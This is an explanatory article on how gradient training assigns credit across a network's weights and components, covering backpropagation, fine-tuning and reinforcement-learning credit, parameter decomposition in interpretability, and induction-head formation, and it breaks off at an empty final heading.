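# Credit assignment in gradient-based training: effects on whole models and on their components

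## How does a training signal reach the parts of a network?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result, and so how much each part should change. It is hard for a chess program, for example, because the program makes dozens of moves before the game ends, every move depends on many internal settings, and the only result is a win, draw or loss. Neural networks pose the same problem on a much larger scale. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, but training scores only the text it produces. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that developers train networks mainly on their inputs and outputs, without regard for the mechanisms in between. Yet each training step changes the model's numbers individually, some a lot and others hardly at all. Whether training acts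 on a model as a whole or on its parts depends first on the rule that turns one score into all those separate changes.

### Parameters, activations and loss

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which change only during training. The numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change with each input.

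Training also needs a loss, a single number that grows as the output moves away from the desired one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, summed over all outputs and training cases. Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

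The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, that gives how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving every parameter a short distance against its own slope:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is any weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice the training program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and repeats the step many thousands of times.

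One could find each slope by changing one weight slightly, running the network again and measuring the change in loss, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs per step. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) puts its advantage over random perturbation at a factor equal to the number of connections. The paper names evolutionary algorithms, which score whole networks without gradients, as the one exception to credit assignment in artificial networks.

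### Which part, and which step

The phrase "credit assignment" covers two problems. Anderson's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (1986), uses the chess example to distinguish them and credits the distinction to Richard Sutton. Temporal credit assignment divides credit for the final result among the successive moves. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as associating actions with their long-term consequences. Structural credit assignment then divides each move's share among the many parts of the program that helped choose it. Tavakoli's thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, describes this as sharing the credit for an action among the component structures or internal decisions behind it.

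When a teacher supplies the right answer for every output, the temporal credit assignment problem mostly disappears, but the structural one remains. Anderson blamed the difficulty of the structural problem for the slow progress of multilayer learning systems up to that time. A change in one layer can enhance, reduce, cancel or reverse the effect of a change in another. Hidden units, which are the units in the middle layers, also have no targets of their own, because a training example specifies only what the last layer should produce.

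### How backpropagation divides the error

Rumelhart and colleagues handled hidden units with the chain rule of calculus. Take a unit j that receives activations aᵢ through weights wⱼᵢ. Its summed input is zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ·aᵢ, and its own activation is aⱼ = f(zⱼ). The backward sweep starts at the output, where the derivative of the squared-error loss is simply the actual output minus the desired one. It then applies three formulas, layer by layer:

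δⱼ = ∂L/∂aⱼ · f′(zⱼ)

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · aᵢ

∂L/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ · wⱼᵢ

The error at unit j, δⱼ, is the rate at which the loss changes as the unit's summed input increases. The middle formula gives the slope of the loss with respect to a weight as the error at the unit the weight feeds, times the activation it multiplies. The last formula carries the error back one layer by summing the errors at all the units that a given unit feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

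The gradient for a single weight is the product of the error at the output, the weight's input, and the strength of the route from the weight to the output. If there are several routes, their strengths add. One output error therefore reaches every weight in the network, though its size generally differs from weight to weight.

A weight may learn little or nothing if its input is always zero or its route to the output is weak. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied small networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits. Some pixels are zero in every image, so the first-layer weights attached to them cannot affect the loss. In one such network, around 20 percent of the parameters had no effect, mostly for this reason. Anderson describes the second case, in which a hidden unit learns little until its connection to an output unit has grown large enough for the hidden unit to influence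 the result.

The output error is enough to give hidden units specialised roles that nobody assigned. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, each of its two hidden units had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image positions, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled to zero at both units. Another of their networks learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. One hidden unit came to separate the English people from the Italians, a second encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also gave correct answers on four cases left out of training. Training had to start from small random weights, because two hidden units with the same connections and weights would receive identical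 gradients at every step and so remain identical.

Backpropagation also works for some problems that unfold over time. For a network that runs repeatedly, Rumelhart and colleagues treat each time step as another layer with the same weights, and average the slopes over the copies. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes this unrolling as reducing temporal credit assignment to structural credit assignment, which it calls "spatial". The reduction requires an unbroken chain of derivatives from the result back to each earlier step, and a lost chess game has no such chain.

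### A network with two paths

A network of four weights is small enough to work through by hand. One input x reaches the output y by two separate paths, and the contributions of the paths add:

y = v₁·u₁·x + v₂·u₂·x

The loss is ½(y − t)², with input x = 1 and target t = 1. Path 1 starts with u₁ = 0.5 and v₁ = 1.0, path 2 with u₂ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.2. Path 1 thus contributes 0.50 and path 2 contributes 0.020. The output is 0.52, the error y − t is −0.48, and the loss is 0.115. The chain rule and one step at a learning rate of 0.5 then give:

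| Weight | Start | Its own input | Rest of its route to the output | Slope | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.48 | 0.74 |
| v₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.24 | 1.12 |
| u₂ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.096 | 0.148 |
| v₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.048 | 0.224 |

Path 1 now contributes 0.74 × 1.12 = 0.829, and path 2 contributes 0.148 × 0.224 = 0.033. Path 1's gain is 25 times larger than path 2's. Both paths received the same error, and either could have supplied the whole missing output, so the difference comes entirely from the starting weights. Path 2's weights are a fifth the size of path 1's, and this factor applies twice. A small v₂ shrinks the slope of u₂, and it also shrinks the effect that a change in u₂ has on the output. Over many steps the paths can end up competing, because the stronger one removes the error that the weaker one would have learned from.

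The optimizer, the procedure that converts slopes into steps, also affects the ratio. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent slopes. On the first step, this moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever its slope. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.1, path 1 would gain 0.16 and path 2 would gain 0.04, a ratio of four.

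### Splitting the fall in loss

The slopes determine how far each weight moves. How much each movement then lowered the loss is a further question, and for a small step calculus gives an approximate answer:

ΔL ≈ Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ

Each term is one weight's share of the change in loss. Adding the terms for all the weights in a neuron or a layer gives that component's share. Lan and colleagues measured these shares throughout training and call them loss change allocation. A share is negative if the weight's movement lowered the loss on the training set and positive if it raised the loss.

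This first-order split fails when the step is long. In the two-path network, it predicts a fall of 0.150, of which 0.144 belongs to path 1, but the actual fall is 0.106. The predicted fall exceeds the entire starting loss of 0.115, which is impossible because a squared error cannot drop below zero. The formula overestimates the fall because it treats every slope as constant over the step, while the slopes actually shrink as the output approaches its target. At a smaller learning rate of 0.05, the predicted fall is 0.0150 and the actual fall is 0.0146, an overestimate of about 2 percent.

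Lan and colleagues found that the first-order estimate is often inaccurate in real networks too. They instead average the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step in the ratio 1:4:1, and subdivide the step if the error is still too large. This correction happens to be exact in the two-path network, where it attributes 0.1016 of the fall in loss to path 1 and 0.0041 to path 2, which add up to the actual 0.1057. Even so, a component's credit after a long step depends partly on how it is calculated. Moving path 2's weights alone would lower the loss by 0.0062, while moving them after path 1's weights have changed lowers it by only a further 0.0019.

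Lan and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers and found that, on average, only 50 to 58 percent of the parameters that had any effect lowered the loss at a given step, depending on the network and optimizer. In one network, a ResNet trained with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, while all the others lowered it. When the researchers froze the first layer at its random starting values, it no longer raised the loss, but the other layers, especially its neighbours, lowered the loss by less, and overall performance did not improve. A layer's share of the change in loss is evidently not a fixed amount that can be removed without affecting the other layers' shares. The method needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which restricted it to small and medium networks, and the percentages may not carry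 over to language models.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapted the split to language models. They divide the loss change for each training example along chosen directions in weight space, each of which can combine many weights, and add a second-order term for curvature. In one test, where a model learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of the digit, while grouping them by the divided curves also recovered the skill of carrying. Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that a smooth total loss can hide many abrupt learning events, because they happen at different times and the sum evens them out.

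### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each block adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. Layers therefore pass their outputs to later layers mainly through the stream.

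An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the current token and the preceding ones, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions to the stream. Each attention block holds several heads in parallel. An MLP neuron operates at one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the resulting multiple of a fixed vector back into the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

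Heads and neurons partly resemble the parallel paths of the four-weight network, because the blocks add their outputs and the heads and neurons share a common error. However, the input to later blocks includes what earlier blocks have added, so an early head affects the output both directly and through the layers above it. Backpropagation sums over all these routes. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in the text, so the slope of a weight is the sum of its slopes at those positions.

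*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an attempt to observe this division. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer with 12.2 million parameters and recorded nearly every weight change, which took about 882 gigabytes. They found no clear relation between the changes from a whole batch and the text in it, so they separated out each passage's contribution and looked at the largest shifts. Many weights of one neuron in the last layer shifted sharply when a passage contained the word "war". The researchers then ablated that neuron (removed its contribution). In a sample of 232 cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation, the prediction changed in 130.

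That is decent evidence of a link, but calling this "the war neuron" would overstate how specific it is, because predictions of "film" changed at about the same rate and the weight record had not flagged that word. The method failed for a neuron in the first layer, where ablation changed predictions involving 330 different tokens and the record had flagged only eight of them.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

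Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it by further training, known as fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ after the prompt and the preceding tokens. Every token has its own target, so every token produces its own error. At the output the error for the correct token's score is its probability minus 1, which has the same form as y − t in the two-path example. A token that the model already predicts with probability 0.99 yields an error of −0.01 and hardly moves any weight. A token with probability 0.20 yields −0.80.

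In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second model trained on human preferences, a unit test for code, or a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem. No chain of derivatives connects the score to the weights, because the model picks each token by a random draw. Policy-gradient methods get round the gap by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens that the model drew. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the classic version, REINFORCE, for a language model:

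∇J ≈ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

J is the expected reward, R is the reward for this answer, and b is a baseline such as the average reward on the same prompt. The training program moves the weights up the gradient of J. Answers that score above the baseline become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. A single reward for the whole answer multiplies the gradient of every token in it.

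Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for training reasoning models, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer in four is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The baseline is the average, 0.25, so every token of the correct answer gets a multiplier of +0.75 and every token of the others gets −0.25. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that all tokens in an answer get the same multiplier when the reward depends only on the outcome. If an answer succeeds because of one good step in the middle, its preamble and filler receive the same positive multiplier as that step. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) calls the multiplier a token's credit and points out that a group in which every answer succeeds, or every answer fails, produces no update.

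Some methods assign credit more finely over the course of an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a method called VinePPO that pauses at intermediate points in an answer, generates several continuations from each, and uses their average reward as the expected result from there. Subtracting that expectation from the actual reward gives a separate multiplier for each point. VinePPO's developers reported gains over their own baselines on two sets of mathematics problems, but the computation required grows with the number of points times the number of continuations. According to the survey, such an estimate does not automatically measure what a token caused.

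All these refinements concern credit among tokens. Even when every token has the same multiplier, the weights change by different amounts, because each token has its own gradient, which backpropagation divides among heads and neurons exactly as it does in supervised fine-tuning. Filler that the model predicts with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, even after multiplication by 0.75. It can therefore move the weights less than the decisive step does, although both are "reinforced equally". Supervised fine-tuning uses the same sum over tokens, with the multiplier fixed at 1 and the text supplied from outside the model.

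### Three meanings of granularity

A claim about the granularity of training, meaning how finely training acts on a model, can answer any of three questions:

- Where is the signal measured? In the two-path network it is the single output. Outcome-only reinforcement learning has one reward per answer, and supervised fine-tuning has one error per token. None of these is a measurement of an individual head or neuron.
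- Which weights move? All four did in the example, by amounts from 0.024 to 0.24. Under plain gradient descent, any weight with a nonzero slope moves.
- Which parts carry the new behaviour? Path 1 supplied 96 percent of the rise in output, although path 2's weights moved as well.

It is easy to confuse where developers measure a training signal, which weights it changes, and which parts of the network carry the resulting behaviour. Even if a reward depends only on the finished answer, the behaviour it produces may sit in a few attention heads or across the whole network. A list of changed weights doesn't settle this either, because a weight can change without contributing much to the behaviour. To find out which parts carry a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on those parts and measure the effect on the output.

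## What counts as a component?

Before researchers can intervene on a part of a network, they have to decide what counts as a part. The gradient does not determine this, because any set of weights has its own gradient, which is the list of those weights' slopes.

The four-weight network from the previous section shows how much depends on the grouping. For a step at a learning rate of 0.5, the first-order formula predicted a fall in loss of 0.150. That one fall divides in several ways:

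| Grouping | Components | Share of the predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| By path | u₁ and v₁; u₂ and v₂ | 96%; 4% |
| By layer | u₁ and u₂; v₁ and v₂ | 80%; 20% |
| By weight | u₁; v₁; u₂; v₂ | 77%; 19%; 3%; 1% |
| By direction of the step | all four, in fixed proportions | 100% |

As the last row suggests, a component can also be a direction in parameter space (the space with one axis per weight) rather than a set of whole weights. Moving along a direction changes many weights together in fixed proportions. The slope of the loss L along a direction d of length 1 is Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)·dᵢ. If d is the direction of the update, training changed exactly one component. The gradient does not rule out this description, but the description is uninformative because it fits every update to every network.

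Plain gradient descent takes the same step whichever set of perpendicular axes we use to describe the weights. Adam's step depends on the axes because Adam rescales the update to each stored weight separately. But this dependence comes from how the program stores the network, so we can learn little from it about what the weights do.

### Layers, heads and neurons

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence against treating the units that engineers build into a network, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, as its components. Early researchers followed a doctrine from neuroscience and studied single neurons, but found that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads have the same problem. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations may span more than one.

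Backpropagation gives little reason to expect each neuron to represent a single feature (a property of the input). Every training example on which a neuron is active and has a route to the output contributes to the gradients of that neuron's weights, whatever the example is about. A network may also have more features to represent than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is present only rarely.

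A standard toy network makes this concrete. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a version that has to pass five input features through two hidden units and reconstruct them on the other side:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, and b is a list of constants. Each column of W is an arrow representing one feature in the two-dimensional hidden space. In networks of this kind, the arrows can end up pointing to the corners of a regular polygon, here a pentagon with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows.

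Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is on. Before the constants and the ReLU, the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding a constant of −0.31 to each output removes the two false positives and leaves 0.69 for the first feature, which longer arrows could raise to 1. But if the first and third features are on together, both their outputs fall to zero and only the output for the second feature, which is absent, stays positive. The arrangement works only because such combinations are rare in the training data.

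Both hidden units in this network are polysemantic. The first responds to all five features, with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. There is no short description of what this unit represents, although the network as a whole has a simple structure of five arrows.

### Directions in activation space

If neurons are the wrong choice of component, directions in activation space are a natural replacement. Sparse dictionary learning looks for these directions by training a two-layer network on a model's activations. The network's middle layer is very wide, but only a few of its units may be active at once, and each unit comes to represent one direction.

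Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with this method. When researchers substituted a dictionary of 16 million directions for the activations at one point in GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 percent as much computation. A larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so a feature for cats becomes several features for different breeds. The directions also depend on the text used to train the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text had one.

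Training changes a model's weights directly and its activations only as a result. A direction in activation space can show that a fine-tuned model now represents something more strongly, but finding which weights are responsible takes further work.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition looks for components among the weights directly. It treats all the parameters of a trained network as one long vector θ and writes that vector as a sum:

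θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a vector as long as θ, so a single component can involve weights in many neurons, heads or layers. Infinitely many sets of components sum to the same θ, so the method adds two more requirements. Few components should be necessary on any one input, and each component should be simple. In the pentagon network, the natural answer is five components, each holding one column of W. When only the third feature is on, only the third component is necessary.

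*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It starts from arbitrary components and improves them by gradient descent, repeating these steps:

1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output.
2. Add up the k components with the highest estimates, discard the rest, and run the network again with only that sum as its weights.
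3. Adjust the components so that the second output comes closer to the first, the full set still adds up to θ, and the active components have lower rank.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads from and writes to. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, measures how much of one pattern is in its input and writes a second pattern in proportion to that amount.

The method recovered the individual features in the pentagon network and worked on two networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, one of which spread the computation over two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom helped develop the method, describe its limitations. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so 10,000 components of a model with 67 million parameters would require storing 670 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and the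 results are very sensitive to it. The recovered components were about 10 percent too small. The method failed when the researchers inserted an extra matrix in the middle of the pentagon network, and it worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

### Random and adversarial ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues propose a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, that changes both the pieces and the test of whether a piece matters. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. Describing one subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Researchers can later cluster subcomponents that work together into full components.

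Instead of estimating importance from gradients, the method trains small auxiliary networks to predict it. For each subcomponent and input they give a number g between 0 and 1, where 0 means that one can ablate the subcomponent by any amount without affecting the output. The training program then multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor

m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

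and penalises any change in the network's output. A second penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent keeps a high g only if the output suffers without it.

The random factors usually prevent the test from discarding subcomponents that cancel each other out. If two subcomponents add +5 and −5 to the same activation, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" pieces at once could discard the pair. Removing one, or half of one, changes the activation. A random test will usually detect this, so both count as important.

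On the pentagon network and a larger, related network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the recovered pieces matched the true columns in direction to three decimal places and in size to within about 1 percent. The method also worked on the version with the extra matrix and on networks of up to three layers. All of these were toy networks whose correct answer the researchers knew or could work out beforehand, and results on the multi-layer ones varied with the random starting point.

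In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied the method to a small but complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Random ablations seldom find the most damaging combination of pieces, so their version also searches for it by gradient ascent. They added a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, because a single rank-one piece can combine several unrelated functions.

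The decomposition allowed 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 main weight matrices, but only about 10,000 were used. On average, 205 of them mattered at any one token. Many had interpretable roles, such as responding to opening brackets or to the word "it".

Attention layers are the most useful case here because they show how poorly suited heads can be as units. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. In the second layer, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it a "previous-token head". Braun and colleagues traced the behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent whose weights are spread across several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating others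 in the same matrix had very little effect.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, again in most of the layer's heads. Some heads therefore contribute to at least two behaviours, each of which uses several heads. The decomposition reduces this mixing of functions but doesn't eliminate it, since the query subcomponent itself has two uses and Braun and colleagues describe another subcomponent, in the first layer, as apparently polysemantic.

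When all the pieces are kept, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance on each token raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training.

The adversarial results are worse. Braun and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A 20-step search for harmful ablations among the supposedly unimportant pieces produced a divergence of 0.83, and a 320-step search produced 40.2. Ablating some combinations of these pieces therefore badly damages the output. Braun and colleagues do not think complete robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can exploit chance interference among circuitry the model is not using, but they have no settled view of how much robustness is enough.

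That uncertainty affects how many components one counts for a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", six subcomponents are enough for the model to predict "her" with probability 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. When an adversary chooses how far to ablate the other subcomponents, the probability drops below 0.0005. A set selected to withstand adversarial ablation has 150 subcomponents, and even this set is incomplete.

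### Looking for subnetworks in the gradients

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, divide up gradients instead. For each input, their method compares the network's output with its output on another input chosen at random, and computes the gradient of the difference. It then learns a set of directions in parameter space from which a few at a time can approximately rebuild any of these gradients:

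∇D ≈ V_out · Λ · V_in · ∇D

D is the difference between the two outputs. V_in converts the gradient into one coefficient per direction, Λ sets all but the largest coefficients to zero, and V_out converts the remaining coefficients back into weight changes. Chrisman and colleagues call the learned directions subnetworks, although each can involve every weight to some degree. The gradients come from a trained network and an artificial comparison, so they are not a record of the updates made during training.

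On the pentagon network, the method found one direction per feature. It rebuilt the gradients with 19 percent error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. In a second toy network, with ten inputs and overlapping circuits, the error was 6.4 percent, and the coefficients the researchers read from the directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). The method also found one direction per input in a deeper network that squared each of five inputs, but the error was 32 percent. Part of that error probably came from a setting that allowed fewer than one direction per example on average.

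Moving the weights along one of these directions mostly affected the matching output. In the squaring network this held for fairly long moves, though very long ones began to disturb the other outputs. This is encouraging, because the method relies on slopes at a single point, which may not hold further away.

The number and complexity of the parts still depend largely on the researcher's choices. When allowed only three directions for the squaring network, the method found three of the five functions. In another test, inputs were grouped so that each circuit should have rank 5, but rank-1 directions fitted the gradients almost as well as rank-5 ones.

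Chrisman and colleagues also tried their method on one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Of the 100 directions, one mattered most for predicting "a" after "Once upon", and another for predicting "you" after "Thank". The error was 40 percent, and they present this as a demonstration with little tuning.

### One component or a hundred

Two of these methods, one attribution-based and one stochastic, divided the same matrix differently. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that has to add ReLU(x) to each input x. Both methods split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 components, one per input. For the weights leading out of the neurons, the attribution-based method again gave about 100 components. The stochastic method gave 50 subcomponents that all matter together on every input, which makes them one component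 of rank 50.

Suppose that further training adjusts the outgoing weights so that only the response to the seventh input changes. Under the first decomposition, training changed one specialised component and left the other 99 unchanged. Under the second, it changed the only component, which every input uses. Both decompositions describe the same weights and behaviour before and after training, so whether training changed a component specific to the seventh input depends on which decomposition is used.

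Bushnaq and colleagues think the first decomposition was wrong because k was poorly chosen. But their own method also breaks the matrix into roughly 100 pieces if the penalty on importance is too strong. Similarly, in the language model, an update that strengthened the previous-token query subcomponent would change one component on Braun and colleagues' list and several on a list of heads.

### Judging a decomposition by its edits

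Some ways of dividing a network into components predict the effects of edits much better than others, and this is the best reply to the view that components are only a manner of speaking. The weights of the pentagon network can legitimately be divided by column or by hidden unit. Deleting one column removes one feature and leaves the other four unchanged, while deleting either hidden unit disturbs at least four of the five. An engineer can therefore use only the division into columns to predict what a deletion will do.

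Braun and colleagues tested such a prediction on their language model. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced the pattern it writes with one that favours the letter "o". As they had intended, the edited model completed emoticons as surprised faces without further training, and the edit had limited effects on other text.

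For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples had milder side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but did worse across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to select the training examples.

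I would give the manual edit some weight as evidence, since arbitrary groupings don't usually support predictions of this kind. But it was a single case, and Braun and colleagues say they picked it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The same matrix had at least six of these, so even a successful edit doesn't show whether the proper unit is one of them or all of them together.

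A better sign that the parts belong to the network is that their number does not simply depend on how many the researcher allows. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the activation-based methods they tested found more features as their dictionaries grew.

Researchers could therefore rank decompositions by predictive success without singling one out. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes judging explanations by their faithfulness to the model and their complexity. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is and use rank and frequency of use instead. They also did not very carefully tune the clustering of subcomponents into full components.

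The method may be unable to make some distinctions at all. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that it would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. The method tells components apart by the inputs on which each is unnecessary, and there are no such inputs for these circuits.

If the subcomponents prove to be good units, they could also help describe training. Braun and colleagues suggest, as future work, projecting each gradient onto the subcomponents, so that an update could be described as strengthening some, weakening others, modifying a few and creating new ones. The roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use provide at most that many independent directions for strengthening and weakening, but the matrices hold about 28 million weights, so a large part of a real update could count as modification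 or creation.

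## How do components affect one another while a network learns?

Strengthening one component changes the gradients of the others at the next step, because it can alter their inputs, their routes to the output and the output error.

Components compete because they learn from the same error. Whichever one reduces the error first leaves less gradient for the rest, which slowed the weaker path in the two-path network. Components on the same path also depend on one another. An early component receives little gradient until a later one uses what it produces, as with the hidden unit that learned little until its connection to the output had grown.

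### The neural race reduction

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out both relations mathematically for gated deep linear networks, a simplified class of networks. Units in these networks pass on weighted sums, and gates switch units and connections on or off for each input. A ReLU unit also switches on and off, but its weights help determine when. Saxe and colleagues instead set the gates by hand and treat them as part of the dataset.

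Because gradients add up over routes, a weight matrix that lies on many paths learns faster, other things being equal.

Their main example is a routing task with M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs. Each of the M² tasks is to carry information from one input group to one output group. A network could use a separate hidden pathway for every task, one hidden pathway for all of them, or something in between. If P is the number of tasks that share a hidden pathway, the strength of the hidden weights changes as follows:

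τ · dB₂/dt = (P/M²) · B₁² · [S − B₂B₁²D]

Each pattern in the data has its own equation of this form. B₂ is how strongly the hidden weights carry the pattern, and B₁ is the corresponding strength in the first and last layers, which are assumed to start out equal. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to correct outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale.

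The bracket is the remaining error, which falls to zero as the network learns the pattern. The factor B₁² makes changes in the hidden weights depend on the outer layers, so the hidden weights barely change while those layers are weak. The factor P/M² favours shared pathways. With ten groups on each side, it is 1 for a fully shared pathway and 0.01 for a pathway that serves a single task.

Saxe and colleagues derived these speeds for separate networks with different amounts of sharing. They infer that if one network contains both shared and separate pathways, the shared ones will reduce the error first and dominate the solution. Their simulations support this inference, since networks that started from small random weights and were free to develop separate pathways closely followed the curve predicted for maximal sharing.

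A network with a shared hidden code can also handle combinations of input and output groups that were not in its training data, while a network with separate pathways cannot. In the simulations, performance on new combinations became reliable once training covered about 40 percent of all combinations. The threshold was about the same when Saxe and colleagues used transformed versions of the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

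The theory has two main limits. It takes the gates as given, so it does not explain how an ordinary network comes to divide its inputs among pathways. On exclusive-or, a small nonlinear task, a gated network with four paths closely matched the learning curve of a ReLU network, but the researchers had chosen gates that suited the task. The race also requires small initial weights. With large weights, the network's random features are already rich enough to fit the training data without much change. These networks learned the combinations they were trained on but failed on new ones.

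### The induction circuit

Transformers are a more realistic case. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input text without changing its weights. The best-studied mechanism for this is the induction circuit, which completes repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B.

The induction circuit needs an attention head in each of two layers, and neither head seems useful without the other. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. If token B follows token A, the position of B then also holds information about A. When A appears again, an induction head in the later layer attends to that position and copies B to the output.

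*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly in language models, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In-context learning improved sharply in the same period. When they built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, the circuit could form within a single layer. This is causal evidence that the circuit's formation depends on that contribution, but the experiment supplied only one of the circuit's parts.

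Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, separated the parts more thoroughly. They trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character from the same class as one of them. The network had to give the query's label.

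The standard version had 50 classes of character and five labels, and the researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence. The network therefore could not memorise a label for each class and had to look it up in the sequence. For a long time its accuracy was about 50 percent, because it had learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent, while induction heads formed in the second layer. The network also did well on classes and pairs of labels it had never seen in training.

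### How smooth learning produces a sudden fall

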